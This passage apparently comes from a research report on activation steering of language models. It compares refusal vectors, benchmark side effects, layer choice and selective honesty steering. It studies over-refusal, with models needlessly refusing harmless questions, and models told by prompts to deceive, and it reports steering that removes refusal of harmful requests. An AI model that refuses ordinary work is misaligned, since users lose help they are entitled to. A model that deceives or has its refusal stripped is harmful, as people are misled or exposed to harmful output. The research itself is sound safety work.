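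Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, lowered benchmark scores at least as much as amplifying the refusal feature did. This suggests that the losses came from the edit itself and not from a conflict between safety and capability, so a better method might avoid some of them. This explanation might not hold for difference-of-means vectors, which these experiments didn't test. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with MMLU falling from 68% to 59% and needless refusals on WildGuard rising from 3% to 12%.

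The safety prompt, by contrast, left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged but more than doubled needless refusals on XSTest, so a developer who checked only the first two benchmarks would miss the increase in refusals.

### Both costs on later models

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both over-refusal and capability in three models from 2024. They added a plain refusal vector and tested the models on seven kinds of attack, the harmless questions from XSTest, everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, and two sets of maths problems. Each cell shows the score before and after steering, in percent.

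| Model | Attacks blocked | XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 100 | 92 → 4 | 50 → 10 | 45 → 37 | 81 → 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 → 100 | 97 → 72 | 50 → 5 | 67 → 2 | 96 → 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 → 99 | 82 → 6 | 50 → 4 | 44 → 0 | 79 → 0 |

The vector blocked almost every attack but made all three models much less useful as assistants. Llama refused almost every harmless question that sounded dangerous, though it kept most of its maths ability. Qwen still answered most of those questions but could no longer solve maths problems. Gemma failed at both. The maths scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so the table can't fully separate over-refusal from lost ability.

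These results probably exaggerate what a careful user would lose. Sheng and colleagues included the plain vector as a comparison for their own method and report it at a single strength that blocks nearly everything. A weaker setting would presumably block fewer attacks and do less damage. Aravindan and colleagues report results closer to such a setting on the same Llama and Qwen models, but they didn't measure capability. A usable setting would have to lie between no steering and the extreme in the table, and neither paper measures both side effects of the plain vector in that range.

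There is less evidence for newer models. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced a Qwen3-Next model's refusals of politically sensitive questions from 92% to 24%, while its safety score on a jailbreak test stayed at 99%. The model's score fell on an engineering exam but stayed close to normal on grade-school maths and instruction following. Steering toward refusal, rather than away from it, could affect capabilities differently. The effect may also depend on which kind of harmlessness the vector represents, since when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B with one selective method, benchmark scores fell for honesty but were largely preserved for compassion.

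*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) added a refusal direction to GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. At α = 400, the model refused 53% of the attacks. The corresponding results on harmless prompts failed a manual check, so the experiment gives no reliable estimate of over-refusal.

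## How steering one value changes other behaviours

Steering can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways even when the model still writes fluently and keeps its exam scores. For example, a vector meant to reduce hallucination can change which political opinions the model agrees with. Exams and coherence scores don't detect such changes, so researchers have to test for them separately.

### The SteeringSafety benchmark

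Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small chat models toward one goal at a time and measured what else changed. Their benchmark has 18 datasets covering nine areas:

| Area | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Compliance with clearly harmful requests |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers about demographic groups |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements |
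| Intrinsic hallucination | Contradicting or going beyond a supplied text |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Inventing unsupported facts |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring brands, claiming human traits, prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Science and other exam questions, long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, distorting an opinion while rephrasing it |
| Normative judgment | Everyday moral dilemmas, political opinions |

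Siu and colleagues steered for only the first five areas. Of these, reducing hallucination is the closest to honesty. The refusal experiments removed refusal, which is the opposite of steering toward harmlessness. Siu and colleagues left out steering toward refusal because it is known to make models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. But weaker steering doesn't always do this, so its side effects would have been worth measuring.

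The benchmark compares five methods. One is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from Panickssery and colleagues, which adds a vector to the model's activations. PCA also adds a vector, but takes it from the direction in which the activations vary most. LAT uses the direction in which the differences between randomly paired activations vary most, and adds vectors at several layers.

DIM and ACE find a direction by difference of means and then remove it from the activations. If the direction is (1, 0), DIM turns an activation of (3, 5) into (0, 5). ACE instead sets the first number to its average on the negative examples, which gives (1, 5) if that average is 1.

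For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the best results on validation prompts. They discarded any setting that changed the next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions (a Kullback–Leibler divergence above 0.1).

### Effectiveness and entanglement

Siu and colleagues measure the intended change as effectiveness and the unintended changes as entanglement:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

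entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so raising a score from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. Entanglement is the root-mean-square change in scores across every area except the target. If four other scores change by 2, −2, 0 and −20 percentage points, entanglement is about 10 points. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight and counts improvements the same as losses.

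The next table shows effectiveness divided by entanglement for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Higher scores are better, and a negative score means steering made the target behaviour worse.

| Goal | Model | ACE | DIM | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusal | Gemma | 5.96 | none | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Removing refusal | Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
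| Removing refusal | Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination | Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination | Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Reducing hallucination | Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Reducing bias | Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Reducing bias | Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Reducing bias | Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

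DIM has no result for refusal on Gemma because every setting failed the divergence test. No method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement on bias, so the high ratios for bias come from small side effects.

Steering against hallucination had the worst trade-offs. On Gemma, four of the five methods increased hallucination while also causing side effects. CAA, PCA and LAT may have done badly partly because they steered too weakly. Siu and colleagues normalised their vectors, apparently to length one, and tried coefficients only from −3 to 3. Soo and colleagues, also using Gemma-2-2B, could add vectors of norm 40 before perplexity rose much.

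### Stable reasoning, unstable behaviour

Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2 points in every case. Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, by more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. Some individual changes far exceeded these averages, with scores for social behaviours falling by up to 76%. Removing refusal lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

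Side effects also depended on the method. CAA and PCA both made Llama invent fewer facts, improving its accuracy by roughly 50%. But PCA made it more faithful to supplied texts, while CAA made it less faithful. A developer who tested only for invented facts would miss this difference.

Siu and colleagues also tried removing the divergence limit. This often made steering more effective for refusal and hallucination, but often more than doubled entanglement. A conditional version, which steers only prompts that resemble the target cases, kept most of the benefit with less entanglement. It worked poorly for bias because the test for when to steer triggered on too many ordinary prompts. Even with conditional steering, making Llama more faithful to supplied texts left it more willing to comply with harmful requests, far more biased and worse at moral dilemmas.

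SteeringSafety doesn't measure whether the steered text is coherent, which makes some of these changes hard to interpret. If steering made a model choose answers almost at random, its score on moral dilemmas would fall even if steering had no specific effect on its moral judgement. The divergence limit reduces this risk, but it applies only to the first token of a response, and the conditional version doesn't use it. Steered models also gave so many invalid answers to the political questions that SteeringSafety compared the probabilities of the two options instead. The stable reasoning scores are weak evidence of coherence because the exam answers were one token long.

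### Side effects in fluent text

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) checked fluency before they measured side effects. They studied 67 behaviours, including empathy, thoroughness and strictness of refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each steering vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which every sampled response passed two tests. The response's perplexity under the unsteered model could be at most 20% above normal, and its content had to be varied enough to rule out repetitive loops.

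Here α is a multiple of the average activation's length, so it is close to the ratio r from the start of this report. The limits on α ranged from 0.008 to 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.02 to 0.1 for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.3 to 0.8 for Qwen. A value of α within Qwen's limits could therefore ruin Gemma's text, even though α is measured relative to the activations.

To measure side effects, they steered each model at five strengths within these limits and sampled four responses to each of 96 prompts at every strength. Another language model scored all 67 behaviours in each response, usually from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores and multiplied its slope by the width of the range:

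effect of steering A on B = (change in B's score per unit of α) × (width of A's range)

Suppose the thoroughness score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 as α goes from −0.04 to 0.04. The slope is 5 and the range of α is 0.08, so the effect is 0.4 points. This is the difference between steering against a behaviour and steering toward it, so steering a normal model in one direction would change the score by about 0.2 points.

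Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a small test, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so most of these side effects come from the vectors' particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

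Many vectors made the model either more expansive, giving more examples, explanations and suggestions, or more terse. This pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in effects. Response length alone explained at most 19%.

### Honesty-like and harmlessness-like behaviours

Honesty is not one of the 67 behaviours, but disclosing uncertainty, which is part of honesty, is. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough, even though steering it toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty. A developer who wanted a more candid model could therefore get less complete answers.

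Steering Gemma-3-4B toward detecting harmful intent, a behaviour related to harmlessness, changed only nine other behaviours, compared with 36 for steering toward taking the initiative. However, only one of the six sets of prompts contained borderline harmful requests, so averaging over all six could hide side effects that occur mainly on such requests.

Steering toward clear explanations of refusals had much larger effects. It raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, the largest side effect on that model, and the score for step-by-step explanations by 0.92. It also lowered the score for punchy marketing copy by 0.89. These changes could improve some answers, but a user who wants a short advertisement would probably find the model worse.

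The sizes of these effects are uncertain because they depend on the judge's scores. When one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, the researcher's and judge's rankings agreed well enough to meet the paper's standard on only four, including detecting harmful intent.

### Why directions overlap

Siu and colleagues suggest that the side effects come from superposition, where a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, if the direction for honesty is (1, 0) and the direction for bluntness is (0.6, 0.8), adding 10 units of honesty also moves the activation 6 units toward bluntness. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't isolate the overlapping features.

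The texts used to make a vector could also cause overlap. If the honest examples are longer than the dishonest ones, the difference of means will also reflect the difference in length. Random vectors avoid both problems. In a space with 1,600 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.025, where 1 means they lie along the same line and 0 means they are perpendicular.

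Fine-tuning may make steering one behaviour more likely to affect others. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Overall scores did not show this difference. The paper suggests that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so a vector for one behaviour affects others more.

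Some invented numbers show how a single score can hide this:

| | Stereotyped answers | Fair answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Intended effect | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Unintended effect | 40% | 60% | 0% |

The share of fair answers rises from 40% to 60% in both cases, but in the last row the model stereotypes people as often as before.

### Can similarity between vectors predict side effects?

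If overlap causes side effects, comparing two steering vectors should help predict them. But in Ong and colleagues' experiments, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in effects, and the best adjusted version of it explained 23%.

The cosine similarity between two values' steering vectors is the same in both directions, but the effects of steering often aren't. Among pairs where steering each value changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, meaning that steering one value increased the other, while steering the other decreased the first. Thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty were one such pair.

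Steering toward one behaviour can increase a second even when steering toward the second reduces the first, because the direction that causes a behaviour may differ from the direction that best detects it. Suppose the steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (−0.6, 0.8) for disclosing uncertainty, while the directions that detect them are (1, 0.2) and (0.5, 1). Steering toward thoroughness changes the uncertainty reading by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering toward disclosing uncertainty changes the thoroughness reading by −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.44. The steering vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.6, which wrongly suggests that each behaviour suppresses the other.

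Ong and colleagues built a forecasting method on this distinction. Using 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, they trained a classifier-like probe to detect each behaviour in a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that estimates how a change at the steered layer reaches that later layer. The forecast is

predicted effect of steering A on B = (W × steering vector for A) · (probe for B)

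For unseen vectors, the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. A perfect ranking would score 1, but measurement noise limits the highest achievable score to between 0.83 and 0.91.

The direction of an effect was easier to predict than its size. Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosine similarity was right 66% to 75% of the time on its own largest predictions, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant. The new method's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better overall and works for behaviours that have no reliable steering vector.

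The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected. Ranking behaviours by how much other steering vectors had changed them identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but that ranking requires the full set of measurements, about 128,000 responses per model. For four core safety behaviours, the forecast's rank correlation was 0.18 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 on Qwen, which is too low to certify a vector as safe without testing it.

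Researchers also disagree about whether a steering vector's similarity to a refusal direction predicts a loss of safety. Li and Fastowski's team found that it does, while Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the effect on refusal. Both findings could be right, because Li and Fastowski's team measured resistance to attacks and Ong and colleagues scored responses to ordinary and borderline requests.

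Steering a model for one purpose can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, even when that purpose has nothing to do with safety. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, found that removing the component of the vector that causes this largely restored refusal, while keeping most of the intended effect and adding few needless refusals.

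## Choosing the layer and the token positions

A steering vector that works well at one layer can have no effect at another, or ruin the text. The choice of which layers and tokens to edit can matter as much as the steering strength.

### Why the location matters

An edit changes the model's computation at later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. In an 80-layer model, an edit at layer 26 has more than 50 layers left to influence how the model reads the prompt and plans its answer. An edit at layer 78 has only two, so it can make some words more likely at the current position but has little effect on the reasoning behind them.

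Very early layers pose a different problem because they may not yet represent the behaviour as a clear direction. For the behaviours they tested, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations from examples with and without the behaviour separated about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, they separated suddenly at layer 10 of 32. A difference of means taken before that layer probably captures little about refusal.

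Later layers can also undo an edit. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a single layer and found no change in its behaviour. The edit was detectable at that layer but faded within the next few, which the paper attributes to self-repair, where later layers compensate for a disturbance. Steering a range of layers instead made the effect last to the output.

Steering several layers is a larger intervention than α alone suggests, because the residual stream carries each addition forward. Adding the same vector at α = 0.5 in 14 successive layers adds seven times the vector in total, unless later layers counteract it. Luikham steered 14 layers at once, so his α = −1 is a much larger intervention than α = −1 at one layer. Von Rütte and colleagues saw gibberish when they steered many layers, up to 32 at once, at high strengths.

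### What layer sweeps find

The standard way to choose a layer is to try them all. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and found that honesty recovered most near layer 26 and compassion near layer 29, while steering at the earliest and latest layers worked poorly for both. They also checked this without a judge, by measuring how closely the steered responses resembled the model's responses to an honest prompt. The resemblance peaked at layers 23 to 26.

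The best layer for compassion was close to layer 30, beyond which coherence fell sharply under uniform steering at high strengths. Strengths of 4 and above also lengthened the average response from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

Part of the difference between layers may come from the size of the edit. α multiplies a gap that Herbster and colleagues measured separately at each layer, so the same α can produce an edit that is a larger share of the activation at one layer than at another.

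Other researchers have mostly chosen middle layers too. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at early layers changed its performance little, while steering at layer 15 improved it and steering at some other layers made it worse. The next table shows each chosen layer as a share of its model's depth.

| Work | Model | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
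| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | 41% |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 14–15 | 35–38% |
| Herbster and colleagues, honesty | Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 33% |
| Herbster and colleagues, compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 29 | 36% |
| Luikham | Llama-3.1-70B | 19–32 | 24–40% |
| *TopoSteer* | Llama 8B | 15 | 47% |
| *Steering at the Source*, most personas | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 50% |
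| *Steering at the Source*, most personas | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 71% |
| Herbster and colleagues, both traits | Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 50% |

The layers chosen in the Llama models are about a quarter to halfway through the network. Those chosen in the Qwen models tend to be deeper, so copying a relative depth from one model family to another is risky.

The best layer also depends on the behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) used a specially constructed steering vector and found that the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. For toxicity, the best layers were 10, 20 and 21 respectively, roughly the reverse order. Choosing the best layer can't fix a vector that doesn't control the behaviour. Even at the best layer for refusal in Qwen, the paper reports an "anti-steer rate" of 71%, meaning that steering mostly pushed the model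 the wrong way.

### Steering the prompt or only the response

Herbster and colleagues also compared steering every token, including the prompt, with steering only the tokens the model generates. Each cell in the table gives the trait score followed by the coherence score. They always used the system prompt to instruct the model to show the opposite of the trait. Within each row, both kinds of uniform steering use the same layer and strength.

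| Model and trait | No steering | Generated tokens only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 24 / 94 | 38 / 91 | 75 / 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 25 / 88 | 62 / 93 | 78 / 87 |
| Qwen, honesty | 31 / 94 | 45 / 91 | 80 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 20 / 91 | 60 / 93 | 71 / 95 |

Steering only the generated tokens, and not the prompt, lost most of the gain in honesty. On Llama, it raised the honesty score by 14 points, compared with 51 for steering all tokens, and coherence was only 2 points higher. On Qwen, coherence was slightly lower than with all tokens steered.

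The likely reason is that the instruction to deceive is in the prompt. As the model writes, every attention layer above the edit can bring in information from the prompt tokens. If those tokens are not steered, attention keeps bringing the instruction back in, which works against the steering vector. The first word of the response also comes from the activation at the last prompt token. Steering only the response leaves that activation unchanged, so the response can begin deceptively before steering takes effect. Steering the prompt weakens the instruction before the model starts writing.

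Compassion depended much less on steering the prompt tokens. Steering only the generated tokens kept 70% of the gain on Llama and 78% on Qwen, compared with 27% and 29% for honesty. Compassion may be easier to add word by word because it's largely a matter of tone, while an honest answer in these scenarios has to disclose a particular fact that the prompt tells the model to hide.

Steering only the response might still preserve capability better, but Herbster and colleagues report capability results only for steering all tokens. MMLU would be a poor test of the difference anyway, because the model picks its one-letter answer at the last prompt token, before it has generated any tokens to steer.

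These experiments didn't cover refusal. An attacker's instructions are also in the prompt, so steering the prompt tokens may help with refusal for the same reason, but it could also change how the model processes harmless requests.

### Can a probe find the best layer?

A full sweep takes a lot of compute because the model has to write responses at every setting and a judge has to score them. Training a probe (a simple classifier) on each layer's activations or measuring how far apart the two classes lie takes much less. If the layer where a concept is easiest to detect were also the best layer for steering it, researchers could skip most of the sweep.

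Von Rütte and colleagues found that more accurate probes gave better steering for truthfulness, but the relationship was weak or absent for humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness. They also scored control by dividing the steering effect by the rise in perplexity. For compliance in Mistral 7B, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.17 and the direction from principal component analysis scored 1.00, even though logistic regression generally gave the most accurate probes in their tests and principal component analysis generally gave poor ones. These comparisons were between probes and concepts rather than between layers, so they don't directly test whether probe accuracy is a good way to choose a layer.

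*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tests whether a steering layer can be chosen using d′, a measure of how well each layer's activations separate a behaviour from its opposite. Across three models and several behaviours, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. For example, if the best layer raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, the layer with the highest d′ would raise it to 76.6%. Trying the three layers with the highest d′ and keeping the best raised the median to 97% and took 15 steered runs instead of 110.

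The results were worst for hallucination, the behaviour closest to honesty. All of these tests were multiple-choice, so the chosen layers may not give the best written answers.

Herbster and colleagues' results show that choosing a layer by how well it separates the activations can fail. Their compassionate and dismissive activations were almost completely separate from early layers onward, yet steering early layers barely worked. For honesty, separation peaked around layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 26. But they plotted the separation only at layers 15, 32, 48 and 64, so the true peak could be closer to 26.

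A probe can succeed where steering fails because it can detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe at a late layer may detect that the model is writing a deceptive answer after earlier layers have already determined that the answer will be deceptive. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.004) between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering in one setup, and a fairly strong correlation (0.64) in another.

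*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layers for detection and steering separately. It picks one layer for detection, then measures the effect of steering each layer and selects the five neighbouring layers with the largest combined effect. It steers several layers because the effect was spread across them.

Class separation is therefore useful for shortlisting layers, especially when researchers test several candidates. It isn't enough for choosing the final layer, because it doesn't measure how much damage an edit at that layer does.

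### Steering a few attention heads

Researchers can also steer only some of the components within a layer. The residual stream mixes the output of all earlier steps, so a vector taken from it may include much that is unrelated to the intended behaviour. *Steering at the Source* tried to find the components that produce a persona, such as a humorous or evil one, and to steer only those.

The researchers computed the difference of means before and after each attention and feedforward step. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction changed sharply after the attention step in layer 20 and stayed nearly constant afterward. The same happened at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then scored each head in these layers by the dot product between the head's contribution and the vector for the whole attention step. If the whole vector is (4, 2), a head that contributes (2, 1) scores 10, while one that contributes (−1,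 2) scores 0.

In each model, the same three heads scored highly for every persona. When the researchers set the outputs of these heads to zero in Qwen, the model expressed a prompted persona much less, but its coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Zeroing random heads didn't have this effect on the persona.

Steering just these heads usually gave a better trade-off between trait expression and coherence. When Qwen was steered to be more humorous, the average trait score at a coherence of 80 or above was 17.8 with ordinary residual-stream steering and 60.7 with the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

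The three exceptions on Llama were amplifying evil, sycophancy and hallucination. These exceptions matter less for safety because a developer would want to suppress those traits, and the heads did best at suppressing them on both models. For suppressing hallucination in Llama, the heads scored 91.2, compared with 50.5 for the residual stream just after the attention step and 55.8 for the step's whole output. The suppression tests started from a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, so they resemble Herbster and colleagues' tests with deceptive prompts.

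This approach could plausibly carry over to honesty, given these results and that Inference-Time Intervention already steers selected heads toward truthfulness. But the three heads mainly control style, and admitting a concealed mistake may depend on other heads. There is less reason to expect it to work for refusal, which the paper didn't test. A developer would need to search again for the relevant heads for either value.

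Larger models may also be harder to steer this way. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the relevant heads were spread across several layers, so editing all of them would be less selective. The paper's main comparison doesn't show how much of the coherence gain would remain.

### Choosing a layer for each prompt

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, steer the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, using both a fixed layer for each trait and a layer chosen for each prompt. To find the fixed layer, they make a very small edit at each layer on neutral prompts and pick the layer where it changes the next-token probabilities most. For each new prompt, they find the layer where steering changes the output most. The final edit gives a weight of 0.8 to the fixed layer and 0.2 to the prompt's layer.

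The table gives the average difference between steering toward a trait and steering against it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Both layers | Fixed layer only | Prompt's layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.64 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.80 |

Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the effect of a small intervention at a sensitive layer grows as the model continues from its own output. When they gave the prompt's layer more than 30% of the weight, both the steering effect and general capability declined significantly.

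The comparison doesn't include fluency for each option, so the option with the stronger effect may also have reduced fluency more. With the combined method, Llama's scores fell by at most 2.2 points on MMLU and 6 on ARC-Challenge, a science exam. Ministral 8B lost up to 5.4 points on MMLU and 9 on ARC-Challenge.

They set α as high as possible while keeping average fluency at 3.5 out of 5 or above, but some of the reported scores are below that floor, including a 3.1 on Gemma. In the printed instructions, the fluency judge is also told to rate the personality trait. This is probably an error in the printed version, since responses that scored 1.0 for neuroticism scored 5.0 for fluency, but it leaves some doubt about what the fluency scores measured.

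For honesty or harmlessness, the larger concern is how the method chooses layers. It picks those that change the output most, whether the change is more honesty, more refusals or worse text. The search would need to measure the intended value and the damage separately. The personality results don't establish that combining layers helps with either value, but this is worth testing.

### A procedure for choosing the operating point

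A practical search can start with the middle layers. In an 80-layer model, testing every second layer from 20 to 60 at five strengths and two choices of token positions requires 210 settings, compared with 800 for all layers. Measuring how well each layer separates the classes can shorten the list further, as long as several layers remain.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reduces the number of steered runs in another way. It first steers every layer at α = 1 and α = −1 on validation questions and finds the layer where the two results differ most. It then tests strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and its eight nearest neighbours. For a 32-layer model, this takes 136 steered runs, about half as many as testing all eight nonzero strengths at every layer. The paper selects the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. A developer who wants only more honesty should count only that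 direction, because the combined score could favour a layer where steering mainly increases lying. The rule also ignores quality, so it needs a separate limit on quality loss.

It's best to set that limit before looking at the results. For a chat assistant, it might require coherence of at least 90% of the unsteered level, a loss of no more than 2 points on MMLU, and a win rate of at least 45% against the unsteered model on ordinary requests. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, uniform honesty steering on Llama-3.3-70B met the coherence requirement but would fail the other two badly. If no setting passes, the developer needs to change the vector or method rather than loosen the limit.

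Among the settings that pass, the developer picks the one that makes the model most honest or best protects against harmful requests. When two are about equal, the safer choice is the one whose neighbouring layers and strengths also pass, because Herbster and colleagues found that small changes in layer or strength made uniform steering much worse.

The last step is to confirm the chosen setting on prompts not used in the search, with the same layer in every test. In another experiment, on toxicity, Herbster and colleagues measured the model's behaviour with steering at layer 26 but its win rate on ordinary requests with steering at layer 29. Both layers work well for steering, but the two results describe different steered models.

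## Methods that reduce the cost

When no combination of layer and strength is good enough, a developer has to change the steering method. Some methods steer only the text that seems to need it. Others limit how far an edit can move an activation, or train the model to tolerate steering. All of them have preserved more capability than uniform steering in at least some tests, but they often change behaviour less or fail in new ways.

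### Steering only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary

Uniform steering pushes every token by the same amount, even if the token is already honest. Herbster and colleagues developed two selective methods that first measure where a token lies along the honesty direction. If v̂ is that direction scaled to length one, the token's position is

ρ = h · v̂

The classifier that gave them the direction also gives a boundary m, which separates dishonest activations below it from honest ones above it. Both methods leave tokens above m unchanged. For a token below m, the edits are:

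Steer-to-Target-Projection: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, where s = μ + ασ

Steer-to-Mirror-Projection: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the honest activations' positions. The target method moves every marked token to the same position, s. The mirror method at α = 1 moves a token from below the boundary to the same distance above it.

Suppose the boundary is at 1, the honest average is 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the dishonest average is −1. The table shows where three tokens end up.

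| Starting position | Uniform, α = 1 | Target, α = 6 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The target method moves the borderline token at 0.8 by 5.2, and the mirror method moves it by only 0.4. The honesty experiments used an α of 36 for the target method, which would move the token in this example to 21.

These are the results for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B:

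| Method | Honesty with a deceptive prompt | MASK honesty | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% | 50% |
| Uniform | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% | about 9% |
| Target | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% | about 42% |

The target method made the model slightly more honest than uniform steering did, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 16 points, more than uniform steering did. This happened because the model's activations on ordinary text fell near or below the honesty boundary, which the classifier had learned from honest and deceptive answers about the model's own failures. A chemistry question is neither honest nor deceptive, but its activations still fall on one side of the boundary. The target method treated much of this text as dishonest and moved its activations far into the honest range. The mirror method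 flagged the same kind of text but hardly moved its activations, because they were already close to the boundary.

The mirror method kept MMLU within about 3 points of normal, but it recovered only 38 points of the 69-point honesty gap between the deceptive and honest prompts. The MASK results suggest that it isn't simply a weaker form of steering, since it scored almost as high as uniform steering there while keeping about 10 more points on MMLU.

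On Qwen3.6-27B, both selective methods kept MMLU within about 2.5 points of the normal score. But they raised honesty from 31 to only 66 (target) and 54 (mirror), while uniform steering raised it to 80. Uniform honesty steering had no reported reduction in MMLU, so the case for selective steering is weaker for this model.

### Compassion, toxicity and long conversations

Selective steering worked better for compassion. On Llama, the mirror method raised the compassion score from 25 to 71 and left MMLU unchanged at 82.1%. The target method reached 75 but lost about 4 points on MMLU, and uniform steering reached 78 but lost about 7. A compassionate prompt scored 81. Compassionate and dismissive activations overlap less than honest and dishonest ones, so a boundary between them probably misclassifies less text.

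Herbster and colleagues then tested the methods on a behaviour they hadn't used to develop them. The system prompt told the model to insult people, and they steered it away from toxicity. On Llama, the score for avoiding toxicity rose from 19.6 to 83.1 with the target method and 79.0 with the mirror method. In a separate test across a range of strengths, both methods kept the win rate on ordinary requests between 44% and 53%. Under uniform steering, the win rate was 37% at the weakest setting and 6% at α = 3, where the score for avoiding toxicity rose to 85.0. These results are encouraging for harmlessness, but avoiding insults is mostly a matter of tone, and the experiment doesn't show that the methods could control which requests a model refuses.

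The selective methods also caused less repetition than uniform steering. In ten-turn conversations with an emotionally distressed user, uniform compassion steering raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response from about 4% to about 18%. The share rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method. In the five-turn honesty conversations, it stayed below 5% for all three methods.

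Neither method noticeably slows the model down. Generating a token took 60.9 milliseconds without steering and 60.8 to 61.3 with the selective methods.

### Honesty steering in games and audits

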